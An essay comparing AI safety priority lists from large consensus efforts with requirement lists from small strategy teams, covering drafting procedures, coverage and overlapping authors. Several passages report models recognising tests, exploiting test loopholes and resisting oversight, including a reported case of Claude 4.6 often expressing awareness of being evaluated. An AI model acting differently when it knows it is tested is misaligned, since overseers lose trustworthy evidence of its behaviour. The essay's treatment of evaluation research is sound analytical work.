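# Consensus-Built Priority Lists and Strategist-Built Requirement Lists in AI Safety

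## Priority lists and requirement lists for AI safety

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or the loss of human control. Two kinds of document set out what the field needs. Large groups of researchers and officials publish long surveys of problems worth working on. Small strategy teams start from a future they would accept and work out what must be in place before it can happen. The two often cover the same subjects, such as better tests of AI models, but a listed item means something different in each.

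### Basic terms

Most of these documents concern general-purpose AI. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as models and systems that can do many kinds of task in different contexts. Examples include chatbots that write both essays and code, and AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step work with little human oversight, for instance by controlling a computer. The term excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

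*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) defines a system as aligned when it is trying to behave as some human, assumed to be the developer, intends. By this definition, an aligned system can still fail because it lacks the ability, and a developer with bad intentions could use alignment to make a system more dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) uses "alignment" to mean the work of making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis is mostly on behaviour. The difference matters in practice for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because its tested behaviour looks fine but it is misaligned by the first definition.

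"A safe AI transition" is a looser phrase. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) say the 80,000 Hours Podcast aims to help the world "safely navigate the transition to ...", meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale. Roughly, the transition is the change from today's systems to ones that can do most intellectual work as well as people or far better. It is safe if nothing catastrophic happens along the way and people can still steer the outcome. People disagree about what the world should look like afterward. According to BlueDot Impact's *What makes a good AI safety plan*, a sufficient plan should probably address at least misuse, authoritarianism and loss of control, because solving alignment alone would not remove the other dangers.

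### Two kinds of list, and what they are not

A priority list is a list of work that its authors judge worth doing or funding, without claiming that success depends on each item. A requirement list is a list of conditions that must hold for a stated plan to achieve a stated outcome.

Anwar and colleagues wrote a priority list of 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each about the size of a dissertation, and they encourage readers to pick the parts that suit them. If nobody takes up one of the questions, the field lacks one dissertation, but a missing requirement does much more damage. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on. According to the essay, the plan fails if any one of them is false. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, all eight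 would hold with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Real conditions are probably correlated, which would raise the figure somewhat. This calculation doesn't apply to the 200 research questions, because no plan fails when one of them goes unanswered.

Neither kind of list has to rank its items by merit. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* does, ordering projects roughly by how excited its authors are about them. It is a priority list from a small team, so small teams do not write only requirement lists. Requirements are harder to rank by importance because the plan needs all of them, but a team can still sort them by which must come first or which is most likely to fail.

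A plan contains more than a requirement list does. BlueDot Impact defines a plan as something that answers "who does what, when, how and why?", so a set of goals does not qualify. "Outside auditors can verify where the large stocks of AI chips are" is a condition, which becomes part of a plan once someone has worked out who the auditors are, who lets them in, and why the chips' owners would tolerate the audits.

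Forecasts describe what their authors expect to happen, but they can be hard to tell apart from recommendations. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a detailed scenario in which the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human level at any cognitive work) from 2030 to 2040. The team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the researcher Richard Ngo, who had helped critique the scenario while the team was writing it, objected that it is hard to tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Many others had the same trouble, and Thomas Larsen, a co-author, pointed them to a supplement that separates the two.

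In a comment under the same essay, a commenter writing for the team put the chance that the deal at the centre of the scenario would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040 at around 50%. That would be a weak basis for a prediction, but the plan can still be worth recommending if the alternatives are worse, and the team calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of".

### Four properties of a list

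Four properties are enough to compare two lists: scope, inclusion rule, ordering, and whether the items have owners and dates.

What an omission from one of these lists means depends on the list's scope. Song and colleagues cover only technical research and exclude research on AI policy. The next edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) keeps that restriction but adds a division on societal resilience, which includes incident reporting and other topics that a reader might well consider policy. Anwar and colleagues cover only large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but include weak governance among their 18 challenges. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI capability, leaving out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had addressed.

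The absence of treaties from the 2025 Singapore list is therefore not evidence that its contributors think treaties are unimportant. Song and colleagues write that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for the overall safety of AI. Here "necessary" applies to technical work as a whole, so it does not make any single item on their list a requirement.

The inclusion rule is the test, written or unwritten, that an item must pass to enter the list. Anwar and colleagues wrote theirs down. They call a challenge foundational if assuring safety and alignment would be highly difficult without overcoming it. Among foundational challenges, they give priority to those that are unambiguous rather than speculative, ready for research, and highly relevant to harms from current and forthcoming models. A foundational challenge is not quite a requirement, because a highly difficult task may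 still be possible. The other criteria move the list further from a requirement list, because they give low priority to dangers that are speculative today but would be fatal if real, and to problems that nobody knows how to start on. A team writing a requirement list would have to include any such danger or problem if its plan would fail without an answer to it.

The large documents rank their items less than their titles suggest. The challenges in the survey by Anwar and colleagues are self-contained, so readers can take them in any order. Song and colleagues arrange theirs by stage (assessing risks, developing the system, then controlling it after deployment), which organizes the document but doesn't rank the items by importance. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues go further and single out some priorities as critical in light of the past year's events, including rising misuse and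 AI that resists oversight. They also sort the most urgent research directions by policy area, but they don't indicate which directions within each area should be funded first.

An owner is a person or body that has taken responsibility for getting an item done. BlueDot Impact checks whether plans have clear owners and timelines. Priority lists mostly fail that test, but this does not make them worse as priority lists. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists research directions by policy area with references to chapters, but gives no responsible body or deadline for them. A conference would struggle to supply either. The contributors to the 2025 edition took part as individuals, so they could not have committed their employers to anything. *AI 2040* includes dates and gives governments the leading roles, but assigning a role to a government does not mean that the government has accepted responsibility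 for it.

### One item written both ways

Developers test a new model for dangerous abilities and tendencies before they release it. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) warns that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) reports that when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs often expressed awareness of being tested. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

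As a research priority, close to the form it takes in that document, the item reads:

> Develop evaluations that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it.

As a condition for a deployment decision, it might read:

> The developer does not release the model based on its safety tests until an independent evaluator has shown that the model's rate of seriously harmful behaviour is below 0.5%, counting only tests that the model did not recognise.

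The 0.5% threshold is purely illustrative, but setting a number changes what people can conclude. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests and sees no harmful behaviour. By a standard rule of thumb, zero failures in *n* independent trials puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 3/*n*, which is 0.3% here, so the model passes. Now suppose the model recognised 800 of the tests. If it was on its best behaviour in those, those tests are not evidence of how it acts elsewhere. With only 200 tests left, the upper limit rises to 1.5% and the model fails, even though it still showed no harmful behaviour. This calculation also assumes the evaluator knows which tests the model recognised, which is easy to tell if the model writes "this looks like a test" but harder if it notices without writing it down.

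The deployment condition specifies a decision, a deadline for the evidence, who judges it, the standard of proof, and what happens if the evidence is missing. The research priority specifies none of these, and partial progress counts as success. Bengio and colleagues suggest reducing the cues that let a model recognise a test and watching for suspicious behaviour during evaluation. A paper that did either a little better would advance the priority without bringing any particular model closer to release. Apollo's finding gives a funder with a priority list a reason to pay for more research, but it gives a developer bound by the condition a reason to hold the model back or find some other basis for releasing it.

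That other basis might exist, for example as external safeguards strong enough to contain a badly behaved model. A developer who relied on such safeguards would not need the condition, or not in this form, so it is a requirement only for plans that rest on the model's behaviour in tests. The added detail also gives people more to disagree about. Hardly anyone at an AI safety conference would object to better tests, but a company might well object to the threshold, the choice of evaluator, or the idea that an inconclusive test should delay a product.

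### The main documents

Of the five documents below, all except *AI 2040* are compendia, long texts by many authors that gather problems or findings from across the field. *AI 2040* came out in the week after 4 July 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum names its six authors.

| Document | Date | Authors | Stated purpose |
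|---|---|---|---|
| *Foundational Challenges*, by Anwar and colleagues | September 2024 | 42 named authors, mostly academics | Help researchers, especially newcomers, to find promising research directions |
| Singapore Consensus, first edition, by Song and colleagues | 2025, after a conference in April | More than 100 conference participants from 11 countries: academia, AI companies, governments, civil society | Identify and synthesise research priorities in AI safety |
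| International AI Safety Report, second edition, by Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | A writing team of over 30, with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations | Give policymakers a shared scientific picture of capabilities, risks and safeguards |
| Singapore Consensus, second edition, by Bengio and colleagues | July 2026 | More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, of the same kinds as in 2025 | Update the priorities and drive investment in safety research |
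| *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project | July 2026 | Six named authors from a small forecasting and strategy circle | Recommend a course of action up to the creation of superintelligence |

Two of these fit their category imperfectly. The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it is more a source for priority lists than a priority list itself. *AI 2040* is a story, so readers have to extract its requirements from the plot.

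The compendia are also less independent than they appear in the table. Song and colleagues drew on the first International AI Safety Report and on the survey by Anwar and colleagues. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Report, helped plan or steer both Singapore editions, and advised on the survey. Stephen Casper had a writing role in all four. An item's appearance in all four is therefore weaker evidence of wide agreement than it would be if four separate groups had arrived at it.

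### Breadth and hidden disagreement

Consensus drafting, which means writing a text that a large and varied group of contributors can accept, may broaden a list of priorities, but it may also hide disagreement about what is most necessary. More contributors bring up more problems, and Song and colleagues started from about a dozen earlier research agendas, including ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, before more than 100 people had a chance to comment. But their contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for an international halt to frontier AI development. They can all accept that tests of AI models need work, but they may still disagree about whether better tests would be enough to justify continuing that development.

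A hypothetical case shows how both effects can occur at once. Ana believes that a safe outcome is impossible without tools for reading a model's internal workings. Ben believes the same about monitoring models in use, and Chen about better tests before release. Each thinks the other two subjects are useful but optional. Asked to write a joint list of priorities, they include all three subjects and sign it in good faith. The joint list covers more than any of their individual lists of essentials would, but a funder can't learn from it that each signatory thinks success depends on a single item, or that they disagree about which one. A funder who can afford only two of the items needs to know this.

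So the same round of drafting can make a list broader and obscure which items are necessary. But if every member of a group can veto an item, the list may shrink to the items nobody objects to, and then it covers less than some members' own lists would have.

Small teams avoid Ana, Ben and Chen's problem largely by choosing co-authors who already agree, so the disagreement appears outside the document. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one reader argued that a world with millions of AIs at the level of top human experts would produce superintelligence within a few years, however strict the regulation. A team member gave reasons why a secret project would probably fail, and put its chance of reaching that expert level undetected before 2040 at around 10%. If the reader is right, a condition that all of *AI 2040* depends on is false. We can't tell from the agreement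 of six like-minded co-authors how many other experts would side with the reader.

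## What consensus means in each large document

*AI 2040* has six co-authors, who could reach agreement by choosing each other. A group of a hundred can't, so each large document needed a procedure for deciding what to include. The meaning of an item's inclusion depends on that procedure. Only the Singapore Consensus has "consensus" in its title, but the other two open with long lists of names, so readers could easily take them as statements of what the field agrees on.

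### Four senses of consensus

People use the word for at least four ways of settling a joint text:

- Everything anyone proposes. Each contributor can add items and nobody can take them out, so an item shows that at least one person wanted it there.
- Only what all accept. Every contributor has to say yes to an item before it goes in.
- What nobody blocks. An item stays unless someone objects strongly enough to stop it, and silence counts as consent.
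- An editor's synthesis. One person or a small team hears everybody out and then decides. Contributors may disagree with parts of the result while their names stay on it.

The second and third sound alike but can give very different results in a large group. Suppose 100 people review a draft item and each independently has a 99% chance of accepting it. All of them accept it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Now suppose the item survives unless someone blocks it, and only one in ten of the people who dislike it would do so. Each reviewer then has a 0.1% chance of blocking it, and it survives with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Real reviewers influence each other and drafters reword items to save them, which narrows the gap, but a text that nobody blocked can still contain a lot that some contributors don't believe.

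### The foundational-challenges survey

Usman Anwar conceived and led the survey during the second year of his PhD under David Krueger, and did a large part of the research, writing and editing. He and Krueger announced it on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, and gave Anwar the main credit.

How the other co-authors divided the rest is mostly unknown, because Anwar and colleagues indicate it only with marks beside the names. Besides Anwar, 14 of the 42 authors have a mark for a major contribution, 16 have one for an advisory role, and 11 have no mark. Nothing shows who wrote which section, so a reader can't check, for example, whether Anton Korinek, an economist and one of the 14 major contributors, wrote the pages on jobs and inequality.

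Large collaborations can do better than this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report on the dangers of many interacting AI systems, describes each author's role in one line. Michael Wellman led one section. Wolfram Barfuss led another, and Georgios Piliouras only provided guidance on it. Lewis Hammond, Alan Chan and Jakob Foerster co-wrote both documents, so the difference isn't due to one group caring about credit and the other not.

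Ten people outside the author list gave feedback on the idea and the first outlines. Another 19, plus others who aren't named, commented on the draft. As far as the text shows, none of them had a veto. Anwar and colleagues thank them and take responsibility for all errors and omissions.

The survey omits some of what its authors would have proposed. Krueger, the last-named author, co-wrote a 2020 research agenda on human existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction and comparable disasters. Anwar and colleagues refer readers to that agenda for the "speculative challenges" they leave out. They also leave out several established lines of work, including agent foundations (the theory of what it takes for a system to have goals and act on them) and AI systems whose safety could be proved mathematically. Krueger and Anwar told the Alignment Forum that the survey does not focus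 on existential safety, though they see a growing overlap.

There is also no sign that every author had to accept every item. Anwar and colleagues criticise the agendas of AI companies for lacking diversity and present their own "diverse academic authors lineup" as an advantage, which is close to the opposite of claiming agreement. They come closest to a consensus test in their discussion of limitations, where they describe the challenges they focus on as "imminent, and relatively undisputed". That phrase refers to dispute in the field at large, and they report no vote among themselves on what counts as disputed.

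So the survey fits the fourth sense best. Its lead author was the editor and worked with a written inclusion rule and a lot of help.

Journal review then added a check on quality, but not on priorities. The survey appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which instructs the editors who handle submissions to find at least three reviewers and let the authors respond and revise. The editors then decide whether accurate, convincing and clear evidence supports the claims, and whether at least some of the journal's readers would be interested. A reviewer could use the first criterion to ask for evidence that a given challenge is foundational. But neither criterion requires anyone to compare the 18 challenges with the ones the survey left out, or to judge whether safety depends on any of them.

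The journal version differs slightly from the group's first release. It has four more authors, a new passage on what behaviours a prompt can bring out of a model, and an admission that some sections, particularly the one on governance, lean towards the US, Europe and China. Reviewers may have prompted some of these changes, but the survey doesn't attribute them to anyone.

By academic custom, co-authors are responsible for a paper's honesty and for the accuracy of at least their own part, but they don't have to think its topics are the most important ones. When Krueger and Anwar announced the survey, they warned that their post might not reflect the other authors' views. The warning was warranted because the post contains some strong opinions, including that policymakers and much of the alignment community are far too optimistic about evaluations. It would be a mistake to cite "42 researchers"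 in support of that opinion, because only Krueger and Anwar expressed it in the post.

### The International AI Safety Report

The Report has the most explicit rules of the three, and they give its Chair the final decision on its scope, who writes it, and its content, including the wording of the final version. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, as Chair after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The rules appeared in February 2024, in the principles and procedures for the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), as the Report was then called.

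Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members they nominate. The UK government's rules have the panel meet at least twice during each report, with Bengio in the chair, to give feedback on drafts. A secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits. If panel members disagree about the text, the procedure is:

1. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to consensus.
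2. If that fails, the Chair decides.
3. The panel sees a near-final version, and members who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

A government's nominee can therefore have an objection printed but can't have a sentence removed. This is a deliberate choice, and other designs would distribute power differently. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal for a separate United Nations panel, would let an advisory council amend the report's language by a two-thirds vote on each amendment. The council would also approve the final report, by consensus if possible and by two-thirds if not. The initiative suggested this to encourage political buy-in. A large enough coalition could then rewrite a finding that its governments disliked, while under Bengio's rules it could at most add footnotes. In a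 third design, the member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve its summaries for policymakers line by line and by consensus, which makes those summaries the nearest well-known example of a text that nobody blocks.

The 2024 rules may not all have governed the 2026 edition. Strictly, the parts on organisation and disputes apply only to the first report, which came out in two versions, in May 2024 and January 2025. The UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) confirms that the January 2025 version followed them. For the second edition, the UK government has a notice about the panel and its procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), which it updated in July 2025 while that edition was in preparation. The notice still describes dissenting views as something the Report can record.

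In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the arrangement slightly differently. The Chair still has "ultimate responsibility", but the writing team, under the Chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content. The contributor pages list 33 writers besides Bengio: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. The writers first sent early drafts to outside specialists on each subject, then sent a combined draft to the panel, 24 senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so these companies could comment on the report's account of their own products' risks. The writers considered all this feedback and used it "where appropriate", so they decided what to change.

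The panel had a still narrower role. Its members gave "technical feedback only", and neither they nor the Report endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach. Bengio and colleagues name 29 countries that nominated members, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The 29 include China but not the United States. A nomination commits a government to very little, because its nominee comments on the science, the writers may reject those comments, and the Report recommends no government action.

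The ban on recommendations has been in the rules from the start. It probably makes the Report easier to produce, since nominees of governments with very different AI policies can review a chapter on evaluation methods without arguing over whether to make evaluations compulsory. But it also prevents the writers from setting requirements. They can report that tests before release have become less reliable, but they can't conclude that developers shouldn't release models on the basis of such tests.

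The Chair also controlled the Report's scope. In the foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio says the team narrowed it "following extensive consultation", partly so that the Report would complement a new UN scientific panel. The rules didn't require the people consulted to agree.

Like the survey, the Report is an editor's synthesis, with the Chair and the writing team acting as editor. The clearest evidence is the disclaimer by Bengio and colleagues that the Report does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or any government that supported it. A text containing only what everyone accepted wouldn't need that disclaimer. The Report is more disciplined than the survey because its rules require the writers to state where experts agree and to explain where and why they don't. A citation can safely say "the Report finds", but not "thirty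 countries agree".

### The Singapore Consensus

For the first edition, a committee of eight people from universities and research institutes in the United States, China, Singapore and Canada prepared a consultation draft from earlier agendas. Song and colleagues sent the draft to everyone attending the Singapore conference and revised it over several rounds, using written comments and in-person discussion. The conference took place on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a regulator in the host government.

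The second edition went through the same stages, but its writers started from the 2025 text, which they updated and circulated to a 14-person Steering Committee and all participants. They then revised it in several rounds around a meeting of more than 100 people from 13 countries on 18 and 19 May 2026, and published it in July. All eight members of the 2025 committee were on the new one. Bengio and colleagues name three lead writers, Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, and list the committee among the recipients of the draft. The committee therefore seems to have moved from drafting towards reviewing.

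Updating an old text favors the topics already in it, because they stay unless someone removes them, while a new topic needs someone to propose it. Only about 20 of the individual contributors from 2025 appear in the corresponding list for 2026, so most of the 2026 contributors were commenting on a document that other people had already settled. The newcomers include staff of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. The head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a contributor in 2025, isn't on the new list.

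Neither edition has a rule about who could refuse a change, and neither mentions a vote, a veto, a person with the last word, or a place to record dissent. The sense of consensus therefore has to be inferred from their stated aims. Both editions are meant to "synthesise points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", and Song and colleagues add that they tried to be inclusive of the terms and research topics that people suggested. Together, these remarks imply that one person's suggestion was enough to put a topic forward, and that it stayed unless it met serious resistance. That is the third sense, what nobody blocks. It can't be the first, because a topic that half the room rejected would not be a point of broad consensus. The second would need everyone's explicit approval, and neither edition mentions asking for it.

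Song and colleagues' treatment of vocabulary fits this reading. Because researchers define the key terms differently, they include a glossary and make "no claims whatsoever" that their definitions are better than others. Someone who prefers another definition of "control" therefore has no reason to delay the document.

This assignment is less certain than the other two, though. No published rule defines serious resistance, so the writing coordinators and the committee presumably decided which comments qualified. If they often overrode objections, the process was closer to an editor's synthesis. A record of the comments they rejected would settle the question, but neither edition includes one.

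Excluding policy research avoided many likely objections. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a scientific consensus on technical research priorities, "not a policy document". A participant from a company and one from a campaign group can both accept that interpretability deserves more research. A process that allowed anyone to object would have had far more trouble if the text had to cover whether governments should license large training runs.

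Being listed as a contributor commits a person to even less here than in the survey. Contributors to both editions took part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. The lists name the conference participants who contributed to the process, but neither edition states that each of them approved the final text.

Bengio and colleagues make stronger claims in the 2026 edition. They write that they are encouraged by a "high level of expert agreement on research priorities", and they introduce each policy area with the directions that "experts judge most urgent". But they don't report asking contributors to rate or rank anything, so the available evidence for the agreement is that a hundred people had the chance to object and the sentences stayed in. That is some evidence, particularly since the group included people from rival companies and rival countries. It better supports the claim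 that few experts think these directions are a waste of effort than the claim that most experts would fund them first.

The 2026 meeting also extended the consensus beyond research to practice. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. The report draws on input from leading AI developers about their own practices. Asking companies what they already do is a good way to find principles they won't block, though it may keep out principles they would find very burdensome.

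### Shared sources and shared people

The compendia overlap in more than a few borrowed topics, and this overlap weakens their agreement as evidence. Song and colleagues adopted the Report's definition of general-purpose AI and modelled their three-part structure on the Report, and their chapter on risk assessment opens with a pointer to the Report's matching chapter. Bengio and colleagues call the second Singapore edition an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report.

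The 2026 Report and the 2026 Singapore text both warn that models can recognise tests. The Singapore text cites the Report for this warning and adds evidence of its own, including Apollo Research's experience with Claude 4.6, so it partly repeats and partly confirms the Report's conclusion.

The connections between these documents predate all of them. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2023 paper, *Managing AI risks in an era of rapid progress*, to support their opening argument that the tools for assuring safety are missing. Its first ten authors include Bengio, Dawn Song, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang, who made up half of the Singapore committee in 2025. Andrew Yao, another of the ten, joined the committee in 2026.

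The contributor lists also overlap. The table shows ten people who worked on at least two of the four texts.

| Person | Foundational-challenges survey | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Adviser | Chair | Planning committee | Steering Committee |
| Stephen Casper | Major contributor | Writing group | Writing coordinator | Lead writer |
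| Sören Mindermann | | Scientific adviser to the Chair | Writing coordinator | Lead writer |
| Stuart Russell | | Senior adviser | Planning committee | Steering Committee |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | | Senior adviser | Planning committee | Steering Committee |
| Tegan Maharaj | Adviser | | Planning committee | Steering Committee |
| Kwan Yee Ng | | Writing group | Contributor | Writing coordinator |
| Ben Bucknall | Commented on the draft | Chapter lead | | Contributor |
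| Alan Chan | Adviser | Informal reviewer | | Contributor |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Adviser | Writing group | | |

The overlap is greatest among the people who did the writing. Two of the three lead writers of the 2026 Singapore text also worked on the Report published five months earlier. One of the Report's two lead writers, Stephen Clare, and two of its three chapter leads, Bucknall and Malcolm Murray, appear among the Singapore contributors. Few people have the time and knowledge to write such documents, and someone who has just read several hundred papers for one is an obvious recruit for the next. But if those writers share a blind spot, a large part of the compendium literature may have it too. The hundred or so other participants could have pointed it out, depending on how closely they read a long draft between rounds of comment.

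The overlap extends to small strategy teams. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the strategy group Forethought are both in the Report's writing group. Eli Lifland, known for forecasting work with the AI Futures Project, reviewed the Report informally. The Report's connection to *AI 2040* is weak compared with its connection to Forethought, because an informal reviewer may have read only one section.

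A writer in that position might firmly believe that one safeguard matters more than all the others. In a paper for a small strategy group, they can open with that claim and build the argument on it, and only their co-authors have to agree. In the Report, they have to present it as one view in the literature, alongside the evidence against it, without recommending anything. Outside specialists, companies and the nominees of about 30 governments then comment on the passage, and the Chair can still change the wording. At the Singapore conference, the safeguard would probably be listed as one research topic among dozens that nobody objected to. The writer's opinion is the same in all three cases, so a difference between two lists is weak evidence that the people behind them disagree.

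## How much ground each kind of list covers

Two lists can differ even if their authors agree, but the difference matters to anyone who reads only one of them. A funder working from a list that omits AI-assisted coups is unlikely to pay for research on them, whatever the authors privately believed. A document with a hundred contributors doesn't always have fewer such gaps than a paper by two people.

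### Measuring coverage

A list's coverage is the share of problems in a stated reference set that it includes. If the set has 20 problems and the list includes 12, its coverage is 60%. Evaluators have to choose the set before reading the lists, because otherwise they could produce almost any score by picking problems they know a list includes or omits.

*The AI risk repository* (2024) draws on 43 documents that classify the risks of AI, found by searching more than 17,000 articles. Those documents contained 777 risks between them, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI. The repository has since grown by 31 documents.

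A set built from existing lists can't include a problem that nobody has listed, though, and it contains little on problems that few people have listed. Only 3% of the documents in the repository address AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people ought to respect, and 7% address the risks of many AI systems interacting. The repository was also one of the sources for the 2025 Singapore Consensus, so using it to measure that text's coverage would make the coverage look broader than it is.

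A coverage score also doesn't measure depth. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), a study of US government documents, measures the two separately. Of the 123 documents that mention AI with dangerous capabilities, only 40 cover the subject well. For more than half of the risks in the study, less than a third of the documents that mention the risk cover it well.

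A requirement list includes only what its plan needs, so coverage is mainly useful for judging documents that try to survey a field.

### What the large documents contain

Anwar and colleagues sort their 18 challenges into three categories. Seven concern the scientific understanding of language models, such as how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Six concern development and deployment, including unreliable tests and prompts that get around a model's safeguards ("jailbreaks"). The last five concern society, including whose values a model should reflect, misuse, jobs and governance.

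Thirteen of the 18 challenges are described as fully technical, but governance has the most research questions, with 34 of the 214. These include whether governments should moderate the pace of AI progress and what the pros and cons of compulsory licences for developing frontier AI are.

Anwar and colleagues cover only language models, so they leave out recommender systems, robots and generative models for biology. They also admit that they focus more on the parts of the social challenges that research might solve.

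Song and colleagues use a three-stage structure: risk assessment, development and control. Risk assessment has seven sections, ranging from audits and field tests to loss of control. Development follows the engineering sequence of specifying what the system should do, building it, and verifying that it meets the specification. Control covers monitoring individual systems, monitoring the wider supply and use of AI, and societal resilience, which gets a single paragraph. Song and colleagues exclude policy research, so most of the survey's 34 governance questions don't fit into their structure.

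However, Song and colleagues include two lines of work that Anwar and colleagues left out: the theory of agents and AI systems with mathematically guaranteed safety. This could be a benefit of having more contributors, or it could reflect who wrote the first draft. Three of the eight committee members who prepared it, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, co-wrote the main paper that Song and colleagues cite on guaranteed safety. The committee would probably have included guaranteed safety even without the other hundred contributors.

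In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues have chapters on capabilities, risks and risk management. The chapter on risks has eight sections:

- four on malicious use: criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
- two on malfunctions: unreliability and loss of control
- two on systemic risks: labour markets and human autonomy

The subjects dropped after 2025 (bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright) are well known. In the foreword, Bengio gives high uncertainty as one reason to concentrate on frontier risks, where rigorous analysis can be especially valuable. Leaving the broader concerns to other assessments is sensible, provided that policymakers read those too.

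### A wide list by two authors

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), published by Forethought, covers topics much further from the technology. It starts from a forecast that total research effort would grow far faster than before once AI research effort rivals human research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year.

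In their model, research effort has to rise about 600-fold over ten years to produce the technological progress that would take a century at the current pace. In their conservative scenario, it rises about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI catches up with human researchers. Slow experiments and scarce equipment would hold progress back, but they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

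They then ask what such a decade would bring. Their list covers "grand challenges", which they define broadly as developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. Its ten headings include AI takeover, destructive technologies, concentration of power, damage to public reasoning, and abundance, which is listed because people could fail to share it or use it well.

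Three of their subjects get little or no space in the compendia:

- **AI-enabled autocracy.** Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. An automated army and bureaucracy that always obeyed would remove that check.
- **Digital minds.** If AI systems have moral standing, they seem to deserve political representation. But giving each running copy a vote would hand most of the power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.
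- **Space resources.** The Earth receives about two-billionths of the Sun's output. A country or company that claimed resources elsewhere in the Solar System first could turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance without attacking anyone.

Two people could cover this much because they could generate items without relying on what other researchers had already published. Anyone who accepts the forecast can go through war, politics, law and culture, asking how a century of change compressed into ten years would affect each. They also didn't need a hundred people's approval to include a passage on settling other galaxies.

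The items on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list are only as urgent as their forecast is credible. Someone who expects technology to advance at its usual pace has little reason to work on space law this year, but still has good reason to work on jailbreaks. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that their list is incomplete and may be missing most of the technological developments to come.

### Ten items in four documents

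The table codes ten items in these documents. "Present" means the item has its own heading, research question or summary point. "Mentioned" means it comes up only in a passage about something else. "Absent" means it appears in none of the headings, summaries or listed questions. This test could miss a stray remark deep in a long document, but someone using the document as a list would probably miss it too.

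The first five items are subjects of the 2026 Report, the next two are subjects it dropped, and the last three are grand challenges.

| Item | Foundational-challenges survey | Singapore Consensus, 2025 | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI models | Present | Present | Present | Mentioned |
| Loss of control to AI | Mentioned | Present | Present | Present |
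| Biological weapons | Present | Mentioned | Present | Present |
| Manipulation and misinformation | Present | Mentioned | Present | Present |
| Effects on jobs | Present | Mentioned | Present | Mentioned |
| Bias against social groups | Present | Absent | Absent (in the 2025 edition) | Absent |
| Environmental damage | Absent | Absent | Absent (in the 2025 edition) | Mentioned |
| Concentration of power | Present | Mentioned | Mentioned | Present |
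| Moral status of AI systems | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Present |
| Space resources | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |

If only "present" counts, the survey and the two-author paper each score six out of ten, the Report five and the Singapore text two. If mentions also count, the two-author paper scores nine, the survey and the Singapore text seven each, and the Report six.

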